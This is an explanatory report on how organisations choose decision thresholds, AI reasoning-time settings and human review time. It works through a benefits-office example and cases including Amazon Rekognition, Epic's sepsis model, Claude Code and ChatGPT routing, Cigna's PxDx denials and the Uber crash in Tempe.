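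### When the rule fails

The rule works only if *p* is a true probability, meaning that about one in ten claims rated at 10 percent contains an error. A score from 0 to 100 may not be a probability. In the office's test, 5 percent of claims scoring 65 to 69 contained errors, as did 8 percent of those scoring 70 to 84 and 37 percent of those scoring 85 or above. If the office treated the scores as percentages, it would set the threshold at 7 and could stop thousands of sound claims. Instead, it should group past claims by score, calculate the error rate in each group, and flag claims in the groups whose rate exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 7 percent, it would flag claims scoring 70 or above.

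The derivation also assumes that reviewers catch every flagged error. If they overlook a fifth of them, flagging prevents only 0.8*pM* of expected cost, and the cut-off rises from 7.1 to 8.8 percent. Claims scoring 70 to 84 would then no longer be worth flagging, and the office would do better with a threshold of 85 or with more careful reviews.

The formula also assumes that each type of error does the same harm in every claim, but a week's delay can be a nuisance to one claimant and make another miss rent. It also treats each claim separately, even though every claim added to a long queue delays the ones behind it. An office with few reviewers may therefore need a higher threshold than the formula gives.

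### Amazon's default for matching faces

A default threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another, as the dispute over Amazon's Rekognition showed. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a set of 25,000 public arrest photos. The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80 percent. The test cost $12.33, according to Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

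Amazon objected to the test's 80 percent threshold. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that sells Rekognition, called 80 percent acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and said that Amazon advised police to use at least 95 percent. A day later, according to BuzzFeed News, Amazon raised its recommendation to 99 percent, the figure given in *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* (Wood, 2018), a blog post by an AWS general manager. GeekWire reports that Amazon repeated the test at 99 percent with 850,000 faces and found no misidentifications.

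This result supports Amazon's argument, because a larger database gives more chances for a false match. But Amazon ran the test itself, and counting false matches doesn't show how many real suspects a 99 percent threshold would miss. The ACLU's test shows the results a customer gets by leaving the setting alone, as some did. The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, then the only known police customer, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Amazon's guidance had also varied. *About Face*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes an earlier Amazon blog post, published with a police client, that used a threshold of 85 percent.

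The default threshold is still 80 percent. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the documentation for one of the search functions, says this value applies when a programmer leaves the threshold blank. Another search setting converts any lower value to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*, so customers can make that search stricter but not looser.

AWS now gives customers fuller advice on choosing a threshold. Its guide to responsible use, *Rekognition face matching*, gives 95 as an example for checking identities and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. It recommends that customers collect representative pairs of photos, label each pair as a match or not, and try different thresholds "until satisfied". Customers can measure the errors at each threshold this way, but they still have to decide what balance of missed matches and false matches to accept.

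Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. The guide reports that an outside laboratory tested Rekognition on six demographic groups at a threshold of 95. In the group with the worst result, 99.99988 percent of pairs of different people scored below the threshold. At that rate, searching a database of 25,000 strangers would produce about three false matches per 100 searches, and searching a million would produce more than one per search. The laboratory used sharp, well-lit photos, so results might be worse with blurred images.

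The question is now moot for most police work, because in June 2020 Amazon stopped police departments from using its face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* presented this as a pause while Congress wrote rules. AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, still contain the moratorium, with an exception for missing persons. Wood had compared a badly set threshold to an oven at the wrong temperature, and AWS quotes him as saying it is reasonable for government to specify the confidence levels police must meet.

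### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals face the same choice with higher stakes when they screen patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold, staff receive an alert.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation that made the model's weaknesses widely known. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard thresholds, detected 33 percent of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. At these rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the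 model catches 33, misses 67 and raises about 240 false alarms.

The second version, from 2022, is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To compare the versions fairly, they set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. Precision ranged from 13 to 26 percent across the sites, against 7 to 14 percent for the first version. The new model thus caught the same share of cases with roughly half the false alarms, which adjusting the old model's threshold could not have achieved. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Those organisations could avoid some of their errors by switching.

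Although each site had tuned the model to its own patients, the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another's threshold. Michigan, for example, would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's.

The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. This removed 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there, though doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help.

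*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model at a score threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for initial evaluation. The preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the model ran without showing its alerts to staff. When the researchers counted each hospitalisation once, the model caught 62 percent of sepsis cases, with six false alarms for each correct alarm. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. They think this rate is probably unsustainable in routine care. They used the standard version of the model, so a hospital that tunes it locally may see fewer false alarms.

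Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues, however, found that an eight-hour mute left the model barely better than chance at distinguishing patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not, because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. Their data come from one health system and cannot settle whether muting is worthwhile, but they are reason enough for a hospital to test the mute and the threshold together.

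### Putting a price on a wrongful accusation

A common objection to the rule is that some harms cannot be valued in money. An honest claimant accused of fraud may lose sleep, friends or a job, and it seems wrong to use a formula to weigh these losses against overpaid benefits.

Defenders of the rule answer that the office already weighs missed cases against false alarms, whether or not anyone has thought about it. When it chooses a threshold of 70 over 65 and 85, it treats a missed case as between 11.5 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the office declines to discuss the ratio, the supplier's ratio stays in force. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that a public agency's choice should reflect its own goals, not the designer's preference.

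This answer is correct that the choice of threshold implies a ratio, but that does not show that anyone endorsed the ratio. An office may flag 300 claims because it has staff for 300. The formula also adds harms together, so enough caught errors could justify any number of false accusations. Someone who believes that innocent people have a right not to be accused will reject adding the harms together, whatever the ratio.

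Changing what a flag does addresses more of this objection than changing the threshold does. If a flag only starts a check, and the office alleges fraud only after a reviewer has found evidence, a false alarm usually causes a delay, which people can weigh against an overpayment fairly comfortably. AWS requires something similar of law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. This safeguard depends on how well the reviewer examines the evidence. If the reviewer approves every flag, people are again accused on the basis of the score alone.

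Officials can also choose a threshold without deciding exactly how many more honest claimants they would delay to find one more serious error. They can ask whether they would delay 12, and then whether they would delay 19. If they would accept 12 but not 19, they can set the threshold at 70. Their answers will probably be better if they first read a few files of people who waited.

### Who pays for each mistake

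The people who set a threshold often bear little of the cost of its errors. Suppose a missed error costs the benefits office 600 euros in overpayment, while a false alarm costs it 8 euros of a reviewer's time. The cut-off is then 8/608, or 1.3 percent, and the office should flag every claim scoring 65 or more. If a nine-day wait also costs an honest claimant 60 euros in late fees and borrowing, the total cost of a false alarm rises to 68 euros, the cut-off rises to 10 percent, and the best of the three thresholds becomes 85.

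A manager could easily choose 65 in good faith, because the office's accounts show overpayments and staff hours but not claimants' late fees. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research on how choices about technology can shift burdens to people who have no say in them. To correct for this, the office needs to find out what delays cost claimants, for example by asking a sample of people whose valid claims it delayed.

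False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. Snow reports that in the ACLU's test, people of colour made up 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. The test falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour, compared with one in 25 of the others. The rates are uncertain because there were only 28 false matches, and the ACLU was campaigning for a moratorium, but the gap is large enough that a police force should test for it on its own photos.

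At Tufts, the threshold of 25 affected young and old patients differently. The model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases among patients under 34. Among patients over 69, it missed a third but raised false alarms for nearly a third of those without sepsis. That older group accounted for a quarter of hospitalisations but about six in ten false alarms, as calculated from the rates that Tuttle and colleagues give.

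These differences do not prove that the hospital should use separate thresholds. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so older patients would pass the same cut-off more often even if the score were perfectly calibrated. But an average for all patients would hide that most young people with sepsis get no warning from the tool. If doctors judge that missing sepsis is worse in a young patient than in an older one, or that they are less likely to suspect it in young patients without an alert, they have a reason to lower the threshold for that group and accept more false alarms there.

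## Choosing how long the system takes over each answer

The benefits office could relax its tool's three-second limit with almost no delay to claims. If the tool waited an hour for late tax records, a claim that then spent nine days in a queue would take less than half a percent longer. Time matters much more when somebody is waiting at a screen, as with a chat assistant or a coding tool, and suppliers of those products have repeatedly changed how long their systems take to answer.

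### Where the time goes

A language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a round of calculation, which usually takes longer in a larger model. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, while the user waits. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes two seconds, but 3,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand add another 30 seconds.

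Suppliers also run safety checks on requests and answers, which can add to the wait. To shorten the wait, a product may send easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a slow one.

| Source of delay | Who normally sets it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | The supplier decides which models each plan includes, and an administrator or user may choose among them | The model's name, unless the product has switched to a substitute |
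| Reasoning before the answer | The supplier sets the default, and users can often change it | The name of the level, such as "medium", but not how much reasoning it stands for |
| Safety checks | The supplier | Usually nothing, unless a check blocks or pauses the request |
| Routing between models | The supplier, though some products let users or administrators turn it off | In some products the model's name on request, in others only a log entry |

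OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists five levels for the assistant, from Instant to Pro. The first four use the same model with increasing amounts of reasoning, while Pro uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. The user's subscription limits which levels are available, and administrators of business accounts may restrict the models further.

Users have less control once they reach a usage limit. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to an older model at medium effort. Some of the models it has substituted at such limits never appeared in its model menu, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

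Safety checks are the hardest delay to see, because unless a check refuses a request, it looks to the user like ordinary waiting. OpenAI says on its help page that real-time checks on GPT-5.6 occasionally affect legitimate requests, but it doesn't say how long the checks take.

### A fast filter before a slow check

Routing resembles a common design for screening, in which a fast filter examines everything and passes only doubtful cases to a slower check. Suppose the benefits office wants to detect forged payslips, and a thorough check takes 20 seconds per claim. The office puts a one-second filter in front of it, which passes on 10 percent of claims. The average time per claim is then

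1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3 seconds,

instead of 20. For 10,000 claims, processing time falls from about 56 hours to just over 8. No claim actually takes three seconds, though. Nine in ten take one second and the rest take 21, so an office with people waiting should look at its slowest cases as well as the average.

The saving has a price, because the filter lets some forgeries through. Suppose 100 of the claims contain a forged payslip, the filter misses 7 percent of them, and the slow check wrongly clears 10 percent of those that reach it. The filter misses 7, the slow check receives 93 and clears about 9, and the office misses about 16 in all. If the two stages miss shares *a* and *b* of the forgeries they receive, the share missed overall is

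*a* + (1 − *a*)*b* = 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.10 = 0.163.

Even a perfect slow check would not catch the 7 percent of forgeries that the filter misses, because those claims never reach it. The office may do better by loosening the filter. If the filter sent 20 percent of claims to the slow check and missed 3 percent of forgeries, the average time would rise to 5 seconds and the share of forgeries missed overall would fall to 12.7 percent.

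The office also needs to know how the 10 percent was measured, because the calculation works only if the figure comes from claims that the filter had passed on. A supplier may instead have tested the slow check on its own and found that it cleared 10 forgeries in 100. The combined system could then miss as few as 10, if the slow check would have cleared all 7 of the filter's misses anyway, or as many as 17, if the two stages missed entirely different forgeries. Running the whole system on the same 100 forgeries would show how many it misses.

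### A lower default in Claude Code

A supplier can also save time by having the same model reason less. Anthropic did this in March 2026 with Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and editing software, and reversed the change a month later. Its engineering post of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes that change and two others that made the product worse.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and explained why in an in-product message. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting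 more prominent, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort level from high to medium, a choice it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Users could return to high with a short command. Some who stayed on medium may have liked the shorter waits, but others probably never opened the setting, so Anthropic had in effect decided for them.

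The second change involved a deliberate trade-off and a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that at each later step the model has a record of why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic shipped an update meant to discard older reasoning once if a user had left a session idle for over an hour. Anthropic accepted that loss to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. But a bug made Claude Code discard reasoning again at every later step. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

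The third change was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added on 16 April to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a supplier adds to every conversation. The model was to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

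Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline and were hard to tell from normal variation. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it from staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

Anthropic describes such long-idle sessions as a corner case, but some customers routinely work this way. Simon Willison, a software developer, had 11 of them open when he wrote *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), his comment on Anthropic's post. He estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. An organisation that tests a tool only on fresh, short tasks could miss the same kind of fault.

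InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs and used latency as an excuse. Computing power was scarce at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports a 48 percent rise in the hourly spot price of the processors that run AI models. This doesn't prove the commenter right, and Anthropic could have had both motives, since clearing old reasoning saves the user's time and the supplier's money. Buyers should still consider how they pay, because pricing affects the supplier's incentives. Longer reasoning raises the supplier's costs without adding revenue under a flat subscription, but it earns the supplier more when it charges by the token.

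### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

Claude Code also passes some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. According to InfoQ, Reddit users complained that it did so more often than they expected and that they could see it only in detailed logs. OpenAI had faced similar complaints in August 2025, after it built ChatGPT around automatic routing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published at the model's launch on 7 August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on how complex the conversation was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user made an explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continually trained the router on measured correctness, which answers users preferred, and when users switched models themselves. The last two signals can miss mistakes, because a user who doesn't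 notice one has no reason to switch.

Routing gave many more people slow answers. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before routing, very few people had been choosing a slow model by hand. The figures don't measure whether the answers got better.

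Critics found the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to send costly requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. On 12 August OpenAI let users choose automatic routing, the fast model or the slow one. In September, after complaints about long waits, it let paying users set how long GPT-5 reasoned and shortened the default for Plus subscribers. Six months later, Anthropic lowered its own default for much the same reason.

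On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the reasoning model. It gave greater choice as the reason, and these users could still select reasoning from a menu. But their default was now GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Under 1 percent of free users had chosen a reasoning model on a given day before OpenAI introduced automatic switching, so most of them probably went back to fast answers for everything. In September 2026 OpenAI also ended automatic switching for the Plus and Pro plans, though ChatGPT Business still has a setting for it.

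Users still cannot control one kind of routing. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could move sensitive and emotional conversations to a model designed for them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the routing happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A year later, OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro but kept it for safety purposes.

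The amount of reasoning a user gets can change even when they choose the level by hand. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened two of GPT-5.2's reasoning levels, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake it also shortened Extended, which people select when they want more reasoning, and it did not correct this until 4 February. OpenAI adds that it adjusts these settings periodically and that thinking times are not comparable between models. An organisation that has standardised on "Extended" or "high" therefore has to measure for itself whether that setting's behaviour has changed.

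### When longer reasoning helps

Suppliers' own results from 2025 and 2026 support longer reasoning for difficult problems. Anthropic writes that more thinking generally produces better output. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3 but reasoned for longer. Expert reviewers preferred its answers in every category OpenAI tested, including science, programming and writing. OpenAI recommended it for questions where reliability matters more than speed and a wait of a few minutes is acceptable.

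Reviewers may prefer an answer because it is thorough, even if it is no more accurate, so OpenAI's reliability test is more informative than their preferences. A model passed a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. o3-pro did better on this test than o3 at medium effort. The test magnifies differences in single-attempt accuracy. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 90 percent of the time on every question passes 66 percent of questions, while one that is right 95 percent of the time passes 81 percent.

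Sometimes there are better ways to improve an answer than more reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens, so a buyer with an old model may gain both speed and quality by replacing it. Training can also make a fast model as good as a slower one at a particular task. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and reported that it now handled conversations with people in distress as well as the slower model did. OpenAI then began sending some of those conversations to the fast model so that people got help sooner. More reasoning also cannot make up for missing information, such as a tax record that the benefits office's tool never received.

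These results come from the companies that sell the models. Averages can also mislead, which may be why Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort reduced performance only slightly, while its users disagreed. Suppose a model completes 90 easy tasks at either high or medium effort, but completes 8 of 10 hard tasks at high effort and only 5 at medium. Switching to medium lowers the overall success rate only from 98 to 95 percent, but it more than doubles the number of failures, and all of them affect people with hard tasks.

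InfoQ cites an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, in which Claude Code shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. This is consistent with shorter reasoning, but Anthropic's other changes could have contributed, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of the effort setting.

### Setting the time for each task

An organisation should first check whether it can make a wait more tolerable without reducing the reasoning. Part of the complaint about Claude Code was that the screen looked frozen, and a clear progress display would have helped. Since October 2026 ChatGPT has been able to start answering while the model is still reasoning and add findings later. This suits someone exploring a topic but is risky if a reader might act on the first paragraph before the rest arrives. OpenAI also sells a faster service for GPT-6 Astra as part of a $500 monthly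 plan, so some buyers can get faster answers by paying more instead of accepting lower quality.

If waiting still has to be weighed against errors, the organisation can choose a setting for each type of task as follows.

1. Write down who waits for the answer, what a wrong one would cost, and whether anybody would notice the mistake before it did harm.
2. Collect past cases with known correct answers. Include plenty of hard ones, and some work that people resume after a break.
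3. Run the same cases several times at two or more settings. Record the errors, the typical time, and the time that only the slowest 5 percent of answers exceed. Count hard cases separately.
4. Work out how much extra waiting it takes to avoid one error, and compare that with what an error costs.
5. Decide what the system should do if time runs out, and whether individual users may change the setting.

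For the fourth step, suppose an assistant drafts letters in 10 seconds with errors in 6 percent of them, or in 60 seconds with errors in 4 percent. Over 1,000 letters, the slower setting adds about 14 hours of waiting and avoids 20 errors, which is roughly 42 minutes of waiting per error avoided. If correcting a mistaken letter takes two hours, the slower setting saves time overall, and it saves more if employees can do something else while they wait. In a test of only 100 letters, the difference would be about two errors, which could easily be chance.

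The settings below are reasonable ones to test first.

| Type of task | Setting to test first | What to do if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact in a document | Fast | Open the document for the user |
| Live chat with a customer | Fast, with a slower model for questions about money or rights | Offer a reply from a member of staff |
| Changing software | High effort, because early mistakes carry into later steps | Stop and leave the existing code in place |
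| Warning of urgent danger | A fast warning, followed by a slower check | Keep the warning active |
| Scoring claims overnight | As much time as the records need | Send the claim to a reviewer |

The results hold only for the version tested, so the organisation has to repeat the test after updates.

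## Deciding what people review and how much time they get

Sending a doubtful claim to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with the tool. The benefits office therefore has to decide which steps people carry out, which claims they open and how many minutes they get for each. The supplier often makes the first two decisions when it designs the product. The time per claim usually depends on a staffing budget that somebody drew up without considering the tool.

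### Which part of the work the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the benefits office, the tool gathers payslips and tax records, analyses them to produce a score, decides whether to flag the claim and, if the score is below the threshold, starts the payment. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The office could let the tool gather and analyse everything and still leave every payment to staff.

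Parasuraman and colleagues rate the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale, from the computer giving no help to the computer deciding and acting without any regard to people. Levels five and six can look the same on a reviewer's screen, and a supplier can truthfully say of either that "staff can always intervene". At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six it goes ahead unless a person objects within a limited time. If a reviewer is ill for a week, claims that the computer suggests paying will wait at level five but be paid at level six.

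The same article warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Checking a conclusion is a different job from reaching one, and it isn't always easier or quicker. A reviewer who collects the payslips will notice that March is missing, but one who receives a finished score may not know what the tool gathered.

People can come into the process at several points, and each arrangement makes its own demands on them.

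| Arrangement | In the benefits office | What it demands of the person | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case | A reviewer opens all 10,000 claims and sees the score | Many hours, and readiness to disagree with a number already on the screen | Reviewers hurry, or copy the score |
| Handling exceptions | A reviewer opens only the flagged claims | Skill with difficult cases, one after another | Nobody sees the errors that the tool missed |
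| Monitoring | A supervisor watches payments go out and can stop them | Attention through long periods when nothing happens, then a fast reaction | Attention drifts |
| Hearing appeals | An officer reopens a claim when the claimant objects | Access to the whole file, and independence from whoever decided first | Most people never appeal |

Having a person decide every case often takes too much time. At five minutes each, 10,000 claims a month take 833 hours. Reviewing only the exceptions takes far less time, but reviewers then see hardly any ordinary claims and may lose their sense of what one looks like. Adding a few randomly chosen unflagged claims to each reviewer's list helps with that and also reveals errors the tool missed. With appeals, claimants have to detect the mistakes themselves, so the arrangement fails if they don't know a decision was made or can't tell what it was based on.

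### Flags, hours and minutes

Suppose staff cuts have reduced the office's reviewing time from 200 hours a month to 120. If *H* is the number of hours and *N* the number of flagged claims, a reviewer has on average

60*H* / *N* minutes for each claim.

Lowering the tool's threshold from 85 to 65 increases the number of flagged claims from 300 to 1,000 and cuts the review time for each from 24 minutes to 7.2. Reviewers with less time overlook more errors, and the table below adds invented but plausible figures for the share of flagged errors they find.

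| Threshold | Claims flagged | Minutes per claim | Errors among them | Share that reviewers find | Errors found | Sound claims delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 300 | 24 | 110 | 95% | 105 | 190 |
| 70 | 800 | 9 | 150 | 72% | 108 | 650 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 160 | 60% | 96 | 840 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 65 sends reviewers ten more errors, but they find twelve fewer. Lowering it from 85 to 70 finds only three more errors and makes 460 more honest claimants wait for their money. The best threshold depends on the detection rates, so the office has to measure how its own reviewers perform at different speeds. Comparing thresholds only by what the tool flags, without accounting for how tired reviewers handle those flags, can favour the worse threshold.

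At a threshold of 65, giving every claim 24 minutes would take 1,000 × 24 / 60 = 400 hours a month, more than three times what the office has. If the office lowers the threshold without adding staff and reviewers still spend 24 minutes on each claim, they finish 300 claims a month and leave 700. After three months, 2,100 claims are waiting, which is seven months' work.

Reviewers also have less time per claim than the average during busy periods. If 400 of the 1,000 flags arrive in the first week of the month, when reviewers have 30 hours, each claim gets four and a half minutes. A claimant who applies on the second of the month then gets a more hurried review than one who applies on the twentieth, though the date is not a good reason to spend less time on a claim.

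The threshold and the number of reviewers are therefore one decision, though different managers often make each part. A fraud manager lowers the threshold to catch more errors, and a finance manager sets the number of reviewer posts from last year's budget. Each choice may be sensible on its own, but neither manager chose the resulting 7.2 minutes per claim. A simple remedy is to require anyone who proposes a new threshold to state how many minutes per claim it would leave, and anyone who proposes cutting posts to state which threshold the remaining staff could support.

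AI can also leave reviewers with less time for each item by speeding up the work they have to check. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes they make with AI. Suppose a senior engineer spends four hours a day reviewing 12 changes, at 20 minutes each. If AI tools triple the number of changes, reviewing them with the same care takes 12 hours. If the engineer still has only four hours, each change gets under seven minutes. The column also cites an eight-month study at a US technology company, where a surge in productivity from generative AI came with mental fatigue, burnout and worse decisions. The study covered only one company, but the calculation above gives a reason to expect the same wherever output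 grows and the number of experienced reviewers doesn't.

### Cigna's denials in batches

Reviews at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, took much less than 7.2 minutes. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used company documents and interviews with former employees to describe a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would pay for each. Software compared the codes on a doctor's bill with the list. Cigna paid if they matched and otherwise sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, to sign the denial. Former employees said the directors signed in batches without opening any patient's file. One said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

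According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have spent 25,000 hours. One director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna built the system partly to shorten reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the design, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so denying the claims would save money only if nobody spent much time on them.

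Cigna (2023) replied that the reporting misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. The company says PxDx matches codes without artificial intelligence, covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and runs after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. In a longer statement, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims in the process, that medical directors review those whose codes don't match, and that a treating doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

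Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the total, the process handled about five million claims in two months, and most patients and doctors gained from the speed. Not every mismatched code needs long study, either. But the 94 percent figure doesn't show what a doctor did with the other 6 percent, and the company declined to answer ProPublica's detailed questions about that. It also doesn't matter here whether the software counts as AI, since a doctor with 1.2 seconds can't check a list's output any better than a statistical model's.

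Appeals can correct wrong denials, but few patients pursue them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that a patient's file can contain relevant information that the codes don't. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5 percent of those patients appealed and all of them won, 1,500 would get their money and 28,500 would not.

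Patients sued, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that an algorithm's decision does not meet that promise just because "a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. At that stage he had to take the patients' allegations as true, and no court has yet ruled on the facts. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial is scheduled for November 2027.

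### The Uber test car in Tempe

Cigna's doctors had almost no time to decide. A person who monitors a machine, by contrast, usually waits for hours while nothing happens and then has a second or less to act.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

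The system had trouble classifying Herzberg and predicting her path, partly because its design took no account of people crossing outside crosswalks. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports from the investigation that the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could not avoid her by braking safely, but hard braking could still have reduced the force of the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called action suppression, which Uber's engineers had added to stop the car from making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It delayed any planned braking for one second and left the operator to take over, by which time the car was about a fifth of a second from impact. The operator began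 to brake after the car had hit Herzberg.

Action suppression, like the benefits office's threshold, trades false alarms against missed cases. A test car that brakes hard for every plastic bag endangers whoever is driving behind it, so the engineers had a reason to want fewer false alarms. In return they accepted more missed hazards and relied on a person to catch them, which nobody can do in a fifth of a second. An operator could protect pedestrians only by watching the road constantly and braking on her own judgement, as if the system weren't there.

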